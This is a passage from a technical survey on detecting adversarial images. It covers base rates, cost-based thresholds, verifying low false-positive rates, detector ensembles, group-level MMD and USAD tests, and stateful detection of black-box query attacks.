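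A detector can lower the base rate of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that attackers choose the easiest way to reach their goal, so a good detector may lead some of them to try something else. A smaller share of its alarms would then be real attacks, even though the detector had prevented others. If the operator switched it off because of this low precision, the attackers might come back.

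### When an alarm is worth acting on

Low precision is acceptable if false alarms are cheap and missed attacks are expensive. Suppose that acting on a clean image costs $C_F$, that letting an adversarial image through costs $C_M$, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If an image has a probability $q$ of being adversarial, acting on it costs $(1-q)C_F$ on average and letting it through costs $qC_M$. Acting is cheaper if

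$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The left side is the odds of an attack after the alarm. An alarm multiplies the original odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the likelihood ratio TPR/FPR. The rule therefore becomes

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial and a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. The right side is then 9,999/1,000, or about 10. A detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 96, so its alarms are worth acting on even though more than 99% of them are false. The weaker detector from the previous section, with a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 28%, has a ratio of only 2.9. For a million images, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit, the totals are:

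| Policy | False alarms | Missed attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all alarms | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Act on the better detector | 9,999 | 4 | 13,999 |
| Act on the weaker detector | 279,972 | 19 | 298,972 |
| Reject every image | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 |

The better detector cuts the total cost by 86%, while acting on the weaker one costs three times as much as having no detector.

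Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if precision exceeds $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$, which is about 0.1% in this example. A requirement like Axelsson's, that half of all alarms be correct, follows from this rule only if a false alarm and a missed attack are equally harmful.

With the base rates from social media, the rule shows how many times more a missed attack would have to cost than a false alarm:

| Base rate | Better detector | Weaker detector |
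|---|---|---|
| 1 in 239 (Weibo) | 2.5 times | 82 times |
| 1 in 1,123 (Tieba) | 12 times | 388 times |
| 1 in 13,000 (Twitter) | 139 times | 4,600 times |
| 1 in 1.3 million | 14,000 times | 466,000 times |

The last row uses the highest plausible rate of barely visible perturbations, given that the sample of four million images contained none. All the figures assume that the detectors work as well on these attacks as they did in their own tests, which is doubtful for the distorted advertisements.

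The rule also helps with choosing a threshold when it is applied to the additional alarms from a looser one. When Xu and colleagues loosened the threshold for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the TPR rose by 22.6 percentage points and the FPR by 3.62, so the additional alarms had a likelihood ratio of about 6.2. The ratio has to exceed 10 in the example, so the stricter threshold is better. If a missed attack did as much harm as 2,000 false alarms, the ratio would only have to exceed 5, and the looser threshold would be better.

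$C_M$ should include only harm that acting on the alarm would prevent. Ho and colleagues note that a correct warning does not help if it comes too late or the person ignores it. If acting on an alarm prevents only half of the harm, the likelihood ratio has to be twice as high.

$C_F$ depends on the response to an alarm. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a social media site might ban users the first time they try to upload a pornographic image, which would make it harder for attackers to keep experimenting. If a site banned users at the first alarm from a detector with an FPR of 1%, a user who uploaded 100 harmless images would have a 63% chance of being banned, assuming independent errors. Asking the user for another photograph would do much less harm than a ban.

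### When a person has to check every alarm

Suppose a missed attack costs $10 and an automatic request for another photograph costs 1 cent, which is the ratio of 1,000 from the example. The better detector's 9,999 false alarms would cost about $100, and its 96 correct alarms would prevent losses of $960.

Suppose a person earning $30 an hour spends three minutes checking each alarm, true or false. Each check costs $1.50, so if a missed attack costs $10, checking saves money only when precision exceeds 15%. At a precision of 0.95%, checking all 10,095 alarms would take 505 hours and cost about $15,100 to prevent $960 in losses. At that precision, human review would save money only if each missed attack cost more than about $158.

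Some companies accept such costs. Experts had to check the 9,000 uncertain pages from the phishing detector by hand, which would take 450 hours a month at three minutes per page. But assuming a fixed cost per alarm is probably too optimistic when there are many alarms, because a team has limited hours and some alarms may wait until acting on them is no longer useful. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to overlook real attacks, as Axelsson feared.

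### Abstaining at a fixed cost

Li and Li included the cost of a false alarm in a model of a classifier that can refuse to label an image. Refusing always costs $e_a$. If the classifier does label the image, the expected cost is $e$ for a clean image, where $e$ is the probability of an ordinary mistake, and $e_q$ for an adversarial one. With $q$ again as the probability that the image is adversarial, the classifier should label it only if

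$$(1-q)\,e+q\,e_q < e_a$$

If $e$ is below $e_a$ and $e_q$ is above it, this means that the classifier should refuse once $q$ reaches

$$\frac{e_a-e}{e_q-e}$$

This is the earlier cost rule in another form. Refusing a clean image costs $C_F = e_a - e$ more than labelling it, and labelling an adversarial image costs $C_M = e_q - e_a$ more than refusing it.

The model also accounts for the classifier's ordinary mistakes on clean images. Li and Li suggest that, without better information, $e_q$ could be the error rate of random guessing, which is 0.9 with ten classes. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2 and the classifier has a 5% chance of mislabelling the image when it is clean, it should refuse once the probability of an attack reaches 17.6%. If the chance of an ordinary mistake is 15%, it should refuse once the probability of an attack reaches 6.7%. If the chance of an ordinary mistake is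 above 20%, it should refuse even if the image is certain to be clean.

With $e_q$ set to 0.9, however, an error caused by an attacker is treated as no more harmful than any other error, so an alarm with a precision of 0.95% would rarely justify a refusal. To represent attacks that do more damage than ordinary mistakes, $e_q$ has to be larger than 1.

Li and Li used a value of 10 when they tested the model on 2,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 2,000 DeepFool images, and they varied the penalty for refusing between 2 and 8. When the penalty was low, the classifier refused all the adversarial images but also many clean ones. As the penalty rose, it labelled more clean images but also some adversarial ones, and eventually it stopped refusing altogether. When it refused more images, it was more accurate on the clean ones it labelled, because it also refused clean images it was unsure about.

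Half of the images in this trial were adversarial, which made refusing much easier to justify. If ordinary mistakes are ignored, a penalty of 2 for refusing means the classifier should refuse once the probability of an attack reaches 20%. Because that probability starts at 50% in an even mix, the classifier should refuse even some images whose features make an attack less likely. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 to reach 20%.

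## Setting and verifying a very low false-positive rate

An alarm can have a likelihood ratio of 2,500 only if the FPR is 0.04% or lower, because the TPR cannot exceed 100%. The operator therefore needs a threshold that almost no clean image exceeds, and enough clean images to verify the FPR.

### A threshold from clean images alone

An operator can set a threshold for a low false-positive rate (FPR) using only clean images. The operator runs the detector on these images and picks a value that only a small share of the scores exceed. For a target FPR of 1%, that value is the 99th percentile of the scores.

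Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a version of this rule that comes with a guarantee. With $n$ clean scores sorted from lowest to highest and a target FPR of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. With 999 images and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990. The new image triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top 10 of 1,000, which happens 1% of the time.

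The number of clean images limits how strict the threshold can be. A target false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 images, and a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the detector can never raise an alarm.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of clean images, so a single set can give a threshold that is too low. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 5,000 images and measured an FPR of 5.58% on 5,000 others. The risk is greater with small sets, such as the 100 images used for SAEgis with a target of 2%. With those numbers, this rule would pick the second-highest score as the threshold, and about one such threshold in 20 would have a true FPR above 4.7%.

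Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule that limits this risk. It picks the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}(1-\alpha)^i\alpha^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The sum is the largest possible chance that the sampled images give a threshold whose true FPR is above $\alpha$. With 50,000 clean images, a target of 0.1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the rule leaves about 38 images above the threshold instead of 50. With 3,000 images, the threshold is the highest score. When Wan and Yang repeatedly drew 3,000 images to set their detector's threshold, the measured FPR ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With 20,000 images, it ranged only from 0.024% to 0.031%.

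### What a stricter threshold gives up

The bell-curve assumption from earlier gives a rough idea of how many attacks a detector misses as its threshold rises. The precision columns assume one attack in 10,000 images:

| FPR | TPR, AUROC of 95% | Precision | TPR, AUROC of 99% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 0.15% | 95% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50% | 83% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 2.2% | 58% | 5.5% |
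| 0.01% | 8% | 7.6% | 33% | 25% |

Precision keeps rising as the FPR falls, but at an FPR of 0.01% even the better detector misses two-thirds of attacks. Real detectors can also miss most attacks at a low FPR. Wan and Yang tested feature squeezing on ImageNet photographs with a target FPR of 0.1%, and it caught 21.5% of the successful attacks from 40-step PGD.

Attackers who know about the detector benefit even more from a strict threshold. Yun and colleagues measured how often an attack on both the classifier and their detector failed, either because the classifier still gave the right label or because the detector raised an alarm. In one version of the test, the attack failed on 68.5% of images at a false-positive rate of 50%, but on 20.7% at a rate of 5%.

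In 2017, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to report at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. They pointed out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or useless.

An FPR of 1% is practical for comparing detectors, because a test on 10,000 clean images produces about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. But it is too high when attacks are rare, because an alarm at this FPR can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 100. Even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of about 30% at the base rate found on Weibo, 8% at the rate on Tieba and less than 1% if one image in 10,000 were an attack.

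### How many clean images a test needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ independent clean images is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The last column below shows the precision at the upper bound if one image in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector catches every attack:

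| Clean images, no false alarms | Upper bound on the FPR | Precision at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 97% |

A test with no false alarms on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images therefore supports an FPR of at most about 0.03%, which still allows three false alarms for each correct one.

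With a TPR of 96%, a precision of one half at this base rate requires an FPR of at most 0.0096%. To show this, the detector must process about 31,200 clean images without a false alarm. A detector with half that FPR would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. One false alarm raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a good detector usually needs a test several times larger than the minimum.

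The images must also be independent of one another and of the images used to set the threshold. A thousand frames from one video provide much less evidence than a thousand separate photographs.

### When the clean images change

All these guarantees assume that future clean images resemble the ones in the test. A new camera, stronger compression or a different subject can raise the scores of clean images, and a strict threshold is especially sensitive to this. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve and a new camera raises them all by one standard deviation. A threshold set for an FPR of 1% would then flag 9.2% of clean images, about 9 times the intended number. One set for 0.01% would flag 0.33%, about 33 times as many as intended.

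Feinman and colleagues had allowed for one such change in 2017 by counting noisy images as harmless. The noise made detection harder. On CIFAR-10, 74.7% of fast gradient sign images had higher dropout uncertainty than their clean originals, but only 68.2% had higher uncertainty than the noisy copies. The researchers reported one AUROC for clean and noisy images together, which does not show how many false alarms noise would add at a fixed threshold.

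Yun and colleagues measured that directly and found that strong random noise raised the FPR to 12.38% at a threshold set for 1%. Compression can raise it further. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, which covers detection of both deepfakes and adversarial images, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) tested 24,404 images. They found an FPR of 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, and 87.2% for those below 50.

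A change of subject can have a similar effect. Wan and Yang set thresholds for an FPR of 0.5% on ImageNet photographs and then ran the detectors on satellite images. GeoLID, which combines local intrinsic dimensionality from several layers, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. Resetting its threshold with 3,000 satellite images lowered the FPR to 0.2% but also lowered the TPR from 84% to 29%, because the scores of clean and adversarial images overlapped.

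Some detectors perform much better. Wan and Yang's own detector, VoteAlign, raised no false alarms on 2,000 satellite images and caught every successful attack with either threshold. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy for its detector on images with random noise. The published precision and TPR imply an FPR of about 3% if half the images were adversarial. That detector evidently still works on noisy images, but an FPR of 3% is about 300 times the rate needed for half of the alarms to be correct when one image in 10,000 is adversarial.

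Resetting the threshold works if the scores remain well separated. Yun and colleagues tried it for five kinds of change with a target FPR of 5%, and the rate returned to between 4.50% and 5.36%. Zhou and colleagues found that small natural differences between two collections of photographs could trigger their test for batches of images. After they raised its threshold until only 1% of the new clean batches triggered an alarm, the test still caught almost all the batches from a PGD attack.

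The operator has to be sure the new images are clean. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a random sample of 30,000 uploads contains about three attacks. With a target FPR of 0.01%, the stricter rule sets the threshold at the highest score in such a sample, which may well come from an attack. Someone should therefore inspect the highest-scoring images before setting the threshold.

### Several detectors at once

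Combining detectors can lower the FPR or raise it, depending on how many of them must agree. Suppose ten detectors each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and that they make their errors independently:

| Rule for an alarm | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector flags the image | more than 99.9% | 9.6% |
| At least two flag it | more than 99.9% | 0.43% |
| At least three flag it | more than 99.9% | 0.011% |
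| All ten flag it | 10.7% | practically 0% |

If ten independent detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined false-positive rate is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Requiring all ten to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but each additional detector is another chance to miss an attack. In a cascade like Li and Li's, nine independent stages that each pass on 98% of adversarial images would together catch $0.98^9$, or about 83%, of them.

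Requiring three votes out of ten would nearly solve the base-rate problem if the detectors' errors were independent, but different detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same unusual images. Suppose all ten detectors flag the same 0.5% of clean images, perhaps very noisy ones, and these account for half of each detector's false alarms. Then no voting rule can bring the FPR below 0.5%, and with one attack in 10,000 images, the precision stays below 2%.

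Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed an ensemble for a different reason. They expected attackers to get past any single detector, but thought that combining "several strong but imperfect predictors" would force attackers to make more conspicuous changes. This works best if any one detector can raise the alarm, although that rule produces the most false alarms. If all the detectors must agree, an attacker needs to fool only one.

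The operator can limit false alarms by making each detector stricter. To keep the total FPR at 1%, ten detectors whose false alarms are independent each need an FPR of about 0.1%. If each has an AUROC of 95% and scores follow bell curves, each then catches 22% of attacks. Together they catch 92% if they miss attacks independently, but only 22% if they all miss the same ones. A single such detector catches 50% at an FPR of 1%.

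Another option is to merge the scores and set a single threshold, as Yun and colleagues did. Their first score measures how poorly small networks reconstruct earlier activations from later ones, and their second measures how much the output changes when the image is altered slightly. At an FPR of 5%, one attack by an attacker who knew about the detector failed on about 17% of images when the detector used either score alone, and on 33.7% when it used both. This supports Hendrycks and Gimpel's idea, but the attack still succeeded on two thirds of the images, and another attack, aimed directly at the merged score, failed on only 21% to 23%.

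### An ensemble with 9.4 times the false alarms

An ensemble can also be worse than its best member. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested one for AI-generated images, where the same arithmetic applies. It used three detectors that produced five scores, and a further model turned these scores into one probability. The researchers had trained that model on other images and tested it on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. They also retrained it on faces, testing it only on those left out of training:

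| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 94.7% | 90.1% | 0.7% | 56.5% | 11.4% |
| Original ensemble | 94.7% | 96.0% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| Retrained ensemble | 98.1% | about 98% | about 2% | about 33% | 4.7% |

The original ensemble and the best single score were equally accurate, but the ensemble raised 9.4 times as many false alarms. If one image in 100 were generated, 87% of the ensemble's alarms would be false. Retraining made the ensemble more accurate than the single score and raised its AUROC from 99.0% to 99.9%, but the single score still had higher precision at low base rates.

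Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Singh and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for every method instead of choosing cut-offs that gave each method the same FPR. A stricter cut-off would have reduced the ensemble's false alarms. The real and generated faces also had different JPEG settings, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Another rule in the study raised an alarm whenever any of the five scores exceeded 0.5. One detector flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces, so this rule produced at least 396 false alarms. Adding more versions of the same detector would provide little independent evidence, because two versions with the same design disagreed on only 14% of images, compared with an average of 34% for all pairs.

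### VoteAlign's 27 false alarms

Wan and Yang designed VoteAlign specifically for a low FPR. It protects CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with text, and uses the activations that CLIP computes anyway. An image triggers an alarm only if it fails two checks:

1. Three small detectors score the activations, and the average of their scores exceeds a threshold set on 50,000 clean images.
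2. A support vector machine, trained separately on the activations, also places the image on the adversarial side of its boundary.

Two of the three small detectors get extra training on the 1% of clean images with the most suspicious scores, because those images determine how strict the threshold has to be. The second check can only cancel alarms, so it cannot raise the false-positive rate above the limit set for the first check.

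The researchers tested eight detectors on 100,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 3,066 successful PGD attack images, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. These are four of the results, with precision calculated for one attack in 10,000 images. TTP measures how adding a border to the image changes the model's response, and CSR measures how filtering out some of the image's detail changes the model's activations.

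| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 27.0% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 9.7% |
| CSR | 99 | 76.55% | 7.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 79 | 21.46% | 2.6% |

At this base rate, VoteAlign would raise 2.7 false alarms for each correct one, compared with 9.3 for TTP. If VoteAlign's FPR were at its 95% upper bound of 0.0372%, its precision would fall to 21%. At its estimated FPR, its precision would be 79% if one image in 1,000 were adversarial. VoteAlign also caught at least 99.48% of the images from each of four other attacks, whereas TTP caught 59% of those from the hardest one.

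To measure the effect of the second check, a support vector machine, Wan and Yang trained ten versions of VoteAlign. On average, the first check alone raised about 77 false alarms per 100,000 clean images, and the second alone raised 47.8. Requiring both checks to agree reduced this to about 29, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8. If the two checks had erred independently, both would have raised a false alarm on only about one clean image in 2.7 million. The actual rate was about 800 times higher.

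The ImageNet result may not carry over to other images. With a looser threshold, set for an FPR of 0.5%, VoteAlign flagged 5 of 2,000 clean photographs of textures, or 0.25%. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would give a precision of about 4%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on 2,000 satellite images, but with that few images, the upper bound on its FPR is still 0.15%. Earlier reports had used the same ImageNet test images, so results on them may have influenced VoteAlign's design.

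All the attacks in these tests targeted CLIP alone. VoteAlign raises an alarm only when both checks flag an image, so an attacker who knows about it needs to get past just one check.

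## Testing groups of images instead of single ones

When attacks are rare, a detector that judges one image at a time needs an extremely low false-positive rate. Some researchers instead test images as a group, so that faint signs of attack in many images can add up. They compare the group with a set of clean images to test whether both came from the same source.

A two-sample test assumes that two sets of images have the same distribution, and it raises an alarm only if the difference between them would be unlikely under that assumption. At a significance level of 5%, about 5% of clean groups trigger an alarm. This false-positive rate applies to groups, not to individual images.

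### Measuring the difference between two sets

Grosse and colleagues introduced such a test for adversarial images in 2017, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD requires a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images. They chose the Gaussian kernel that Feinman and colleagues used to estimate density, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones.

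For $n$ clean images $x_i$ and $m$ suspect images $y_j$, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The test adds together the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same source, images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set, so the result is close to 0.

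Suppose a single number describes each image. The clean images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the suspect ones have 5, 6, 7 and 8, and $\sigma$ is 2. The average similarity is 0.53 within each set and 0.12 between them, so $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.82. Whether that is unusually large depends on the data, so a permutation test finds the threshold by shuffling:

1. Compute the MMD between the clean set and the suspect set.
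2. Mix all the images, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

Eight images can be divided into two sets of four in 70 ways. Separating the odd-numbered images from the even-numbered ones, for example, gives −0.37. Only the original division and its swapped version reach 0.82. That is 2 out of 70, or 2.9%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. With three images in each set, there would be only 20 ways, and even perfect separation would give 2 out of 20, or 10%, so the test could never raise an alarm. With 50 in each set, there are about $10^{29}$ ways, so programs use a random sample of them. Grosse and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times.

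### Groups of 50 digits

Grosse and colleagues looked for the group size at which the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. They attacked a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine, all trained on MNIST. The MMD column compares 1,000 images of each kind with the training images:

| Images | Typical change | MMD | Group size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.105 | – |
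| Attack on the support vector machine | Size 0.25 | 0.524 | 10 |
| Fast gradient sign | Size 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| JSMA | 16 to 20 pixels | 0.14 | 100 |
| Attack on the decision tree | 1 pixel | 0.1 | More than 500 |

The attack on the decision tree left the MMD no higher than for clean digits, and the test did not detect the attack even with 500 images. Running the test separately for each digit class cut the group size needed to detect JSMA to 50 images.

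An alarm from such a test shows that the sets differ, but the cause may not be an attack. Mirrored digits, for example, had an MMD of 0.306, more than twice that of the JSMA images.

These group sizes also assume that every image in the suspect set is adversarial. Carlini and Wagner describe a defender who knows that the set contains either only adversarial images or only natural ones. An operator rarely has such a set. At the rate that Yuan and colleagues found on Weibo, one image in 239, an operator would have to collect about 12,000 uploads to get 50 adversarial images, and the rest would be clean.

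### A dispute about the kernel

When Carlini and Wagner ran the test, it failed even on sets made up entirely of adversarial images. It correctly accepted clean images, but it also accepted a set of 100 MNIST images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, it found no significant difference even with 10,000 adversarial images, one for every image in the test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need substantial changes to detect adversarial images.

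Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such changes. They first confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the usual test fails, and then blamed three features of it:

- The kernel compared raw pixels. Gao and colleagues combined it with a kernel that compares activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, where clean and adversarial images differ much more.
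- Nobody had tuned the bandwidth $\sigma$, and a poor choice can hide a difference. The new test chooses the settings that make the estimated $\text{MMD}^2$ large compared with its standard deviation.
- Shuffling assumes that the images are independent. Four adversarial versions of one photograph are not four separate pieces of evidence, and treating them as such can push the rate of false alarms above 5%. The new test uses a resampling method, the wild bootstrap, that allows for such dependence.

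With groups of 500 images, the new test detected six attacks better than the other two-sample tests in the comparison. But when Gao and colleagues gave an MMD test the local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis scores from earlier detectors, it flagged much more than the intended 5% of clean groups.

This reply shows that the settings were at least part of the problem, but it does not fully answer the 2017 result. Gao and colleagues allowed changes of 6 to 20 brightness steps per pixel value, while Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged less than one step on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Gao and colleagues also tuned their kernel on 500 adversarial images before testing it on other images from the same attack. A defender would therefore need several hundred suspect images to set up the test.

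### Diluting the attacks

Zhou and colleagues identified another weakness of MMD. It mainly compares averages, but the activations of adversarial images often differ more in spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of its images. In the example with eight numbers, both sets have a spread of 0.47, so they don't differ by this measure even though their MMD is large. The reverse can happen when adversarial images scatter more widely around the same average.

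Their test, USAD, combines the difference in spread with a measure of how much each image's activations vary under random noise. On CIFAR-10, with PGD changes of up to 4 brightness steps, it detected practically every group of 10 adversarial images. Gao and colleagues' test detected 29% of such groups and 83% of groups of 50.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a Carlini-Wagner attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together, using perturbations with an average $L_2$ size of only 0.072. USAD raised an alarm for 44.8% of groups of 50 images, while a recent detector for single images detected none of the adversarial images. Testing groups can therefore provide some evidence of an attack even when the perturbations are very small.

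All the images in those groups were adversarial. Zhou and colleagues then mixed PGD images, with changes of up to 8 steps, into clean ones. The table gives the share of groups that triggered an alarm from USAD, with 100 clean images as the reference set:

| Adversarial share | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
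| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

About 5% of clean groups also trigger an alarm, so the results with 1% and 2% adversarial images are little better than chance. The four other tests in the comparison were also weak at these levels. Gao and colleagues' test raised alarms for only 3% to 7% of groups even when a tenth of the images were adversarial.

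### Why pooling helps, and how dilution cancels it

Suppose an attack raises an image's detector score by half a standard deviation, and clean scores follow a bell curve. Testing these images one at a time with an FPR of 5% would catch only 13% of them. Averaging the scores of 100 images cuts the random variation to a tenth. If all 100 are adversarial, their average score lies five of its standard deviations above the clean average, and a test with the same FPR catches the group almost every time.

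If only 10 of the 100 images are adversarial, the average rises by a tenth as much, which is again half a standard deviation. The test then catches 13% of such groups, so pooling no longer helps.

In general, the strength of the evidence is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{N}$, where $\eta$ is the adversarial share and $N$ is the number of images. Halving the share therefore requires four times as many images. Zhou and colleagues derived the same relationship for USAD, with an effective number that also depends on the size of the clean reference set:

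$$N = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

With 100 clean reference images, $N$ rises only from 33 to 91 as the suspect group grows from 50 to 1,000 images. It can never exceed 100, so the detection rates in the table level off.

By this rule, a test would need about 18,000 images in each set to detect a 1% share of adversarial images as reliably as USAD detected a 10% share in groups of 1,000. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, the test would need about 180 million images in each set.

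Groups that large would also make the test react to smaller harmless differences. Even with groups of 50, the two measures in USAD flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean groups when the photographs came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection with the same ten classes.

### From a suspicious group to a suspicious image

A group test gives one result for the whole group and doesn't identify which images are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues also gave their classifier an extra class for adversarial images. USAD's score can be split into contributions from each image, which can be used to rank the images for examination. However, the limit on false alarms applies only to the group as a whole.

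A group test can still narrow the search if attacks come in bursts. Suppose a site divides a million images into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and one group contains all 100 adversarial images. If USAD performs as it did when 10% of the images were adversarial, it has about a 96% chance of flagging that group. But it also flags about 50 clean groups, so only about one group alarm in 50 is correct.

The site could then run a detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 1% on only the flagged groups. If the burst is among them and the two methods make independent errors, the detector would raise 96 correct alarms and about 509 false ones. Its precision would be 16%, compared with 0.95% when run on all the images. If the 100 attacks were spread evenly instead, one group in ten would contain a single adversarial image among its 1,000, and the group test would hardly help.

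### Pooling queries by account

The images from one account are a natural group to test, because attacks can be concentrated in certain accounts, as they were on Tieba. Within an attacker's account, the base rate may be close to 100% even if it is very low overall.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested groups of images to detect attackers who cannot see the classifier's parameters. Such attackers often submit thousands of slightly different versions of an image before they find one that works. The detector checks for this series of similar images rather than for traces in the final one.

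For each account, the detector stores recent queries as short lists of numbers. A neural network $E$ produces these lists and gives similar-looking images similar numbers. The score of a new query $q$ is its average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries $q_i$:

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(q)-E(q_i)\rVert_2$$

A low score is suspicious here. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order. They noted that some earlier work had accepted a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%.

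*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector judges groups of queries and can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to find an adversarial image and triggered 288 alarms, while another needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered practically as many alarms as the design allows. Attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted to the detector still triggered an average of at least 82 alarms for each success.

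At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sent 14,720 unrelated images would trigger at most about 15 alarms. Closing an account only after several alarms would therefore separate heavy users from attackers much better than closing it after the first.

The 0.1% applies only to unrelated images in random order. A user who uploads video frames or several shots of the same scene also sends similar images and could trigger many more alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) point out that developers usually balance detection against false alarms by picking thresholds that happen to work well. The paper derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such systems.

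The approach also depends on keeping the classifier secret and on making new accounts costly. Chen and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10, with a service that returned labels but no confidence scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to get past such detectors still succeeded, but only with a large amount of added noise.

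Checking a user's query history cannot detect an adversarial image that the attacker made on another network and submitted only once. Chen and colleagues proposed adding a form of adversarial training to defend against such images. In their test, it cut the success rate of fast gradient sign images made on another network from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.
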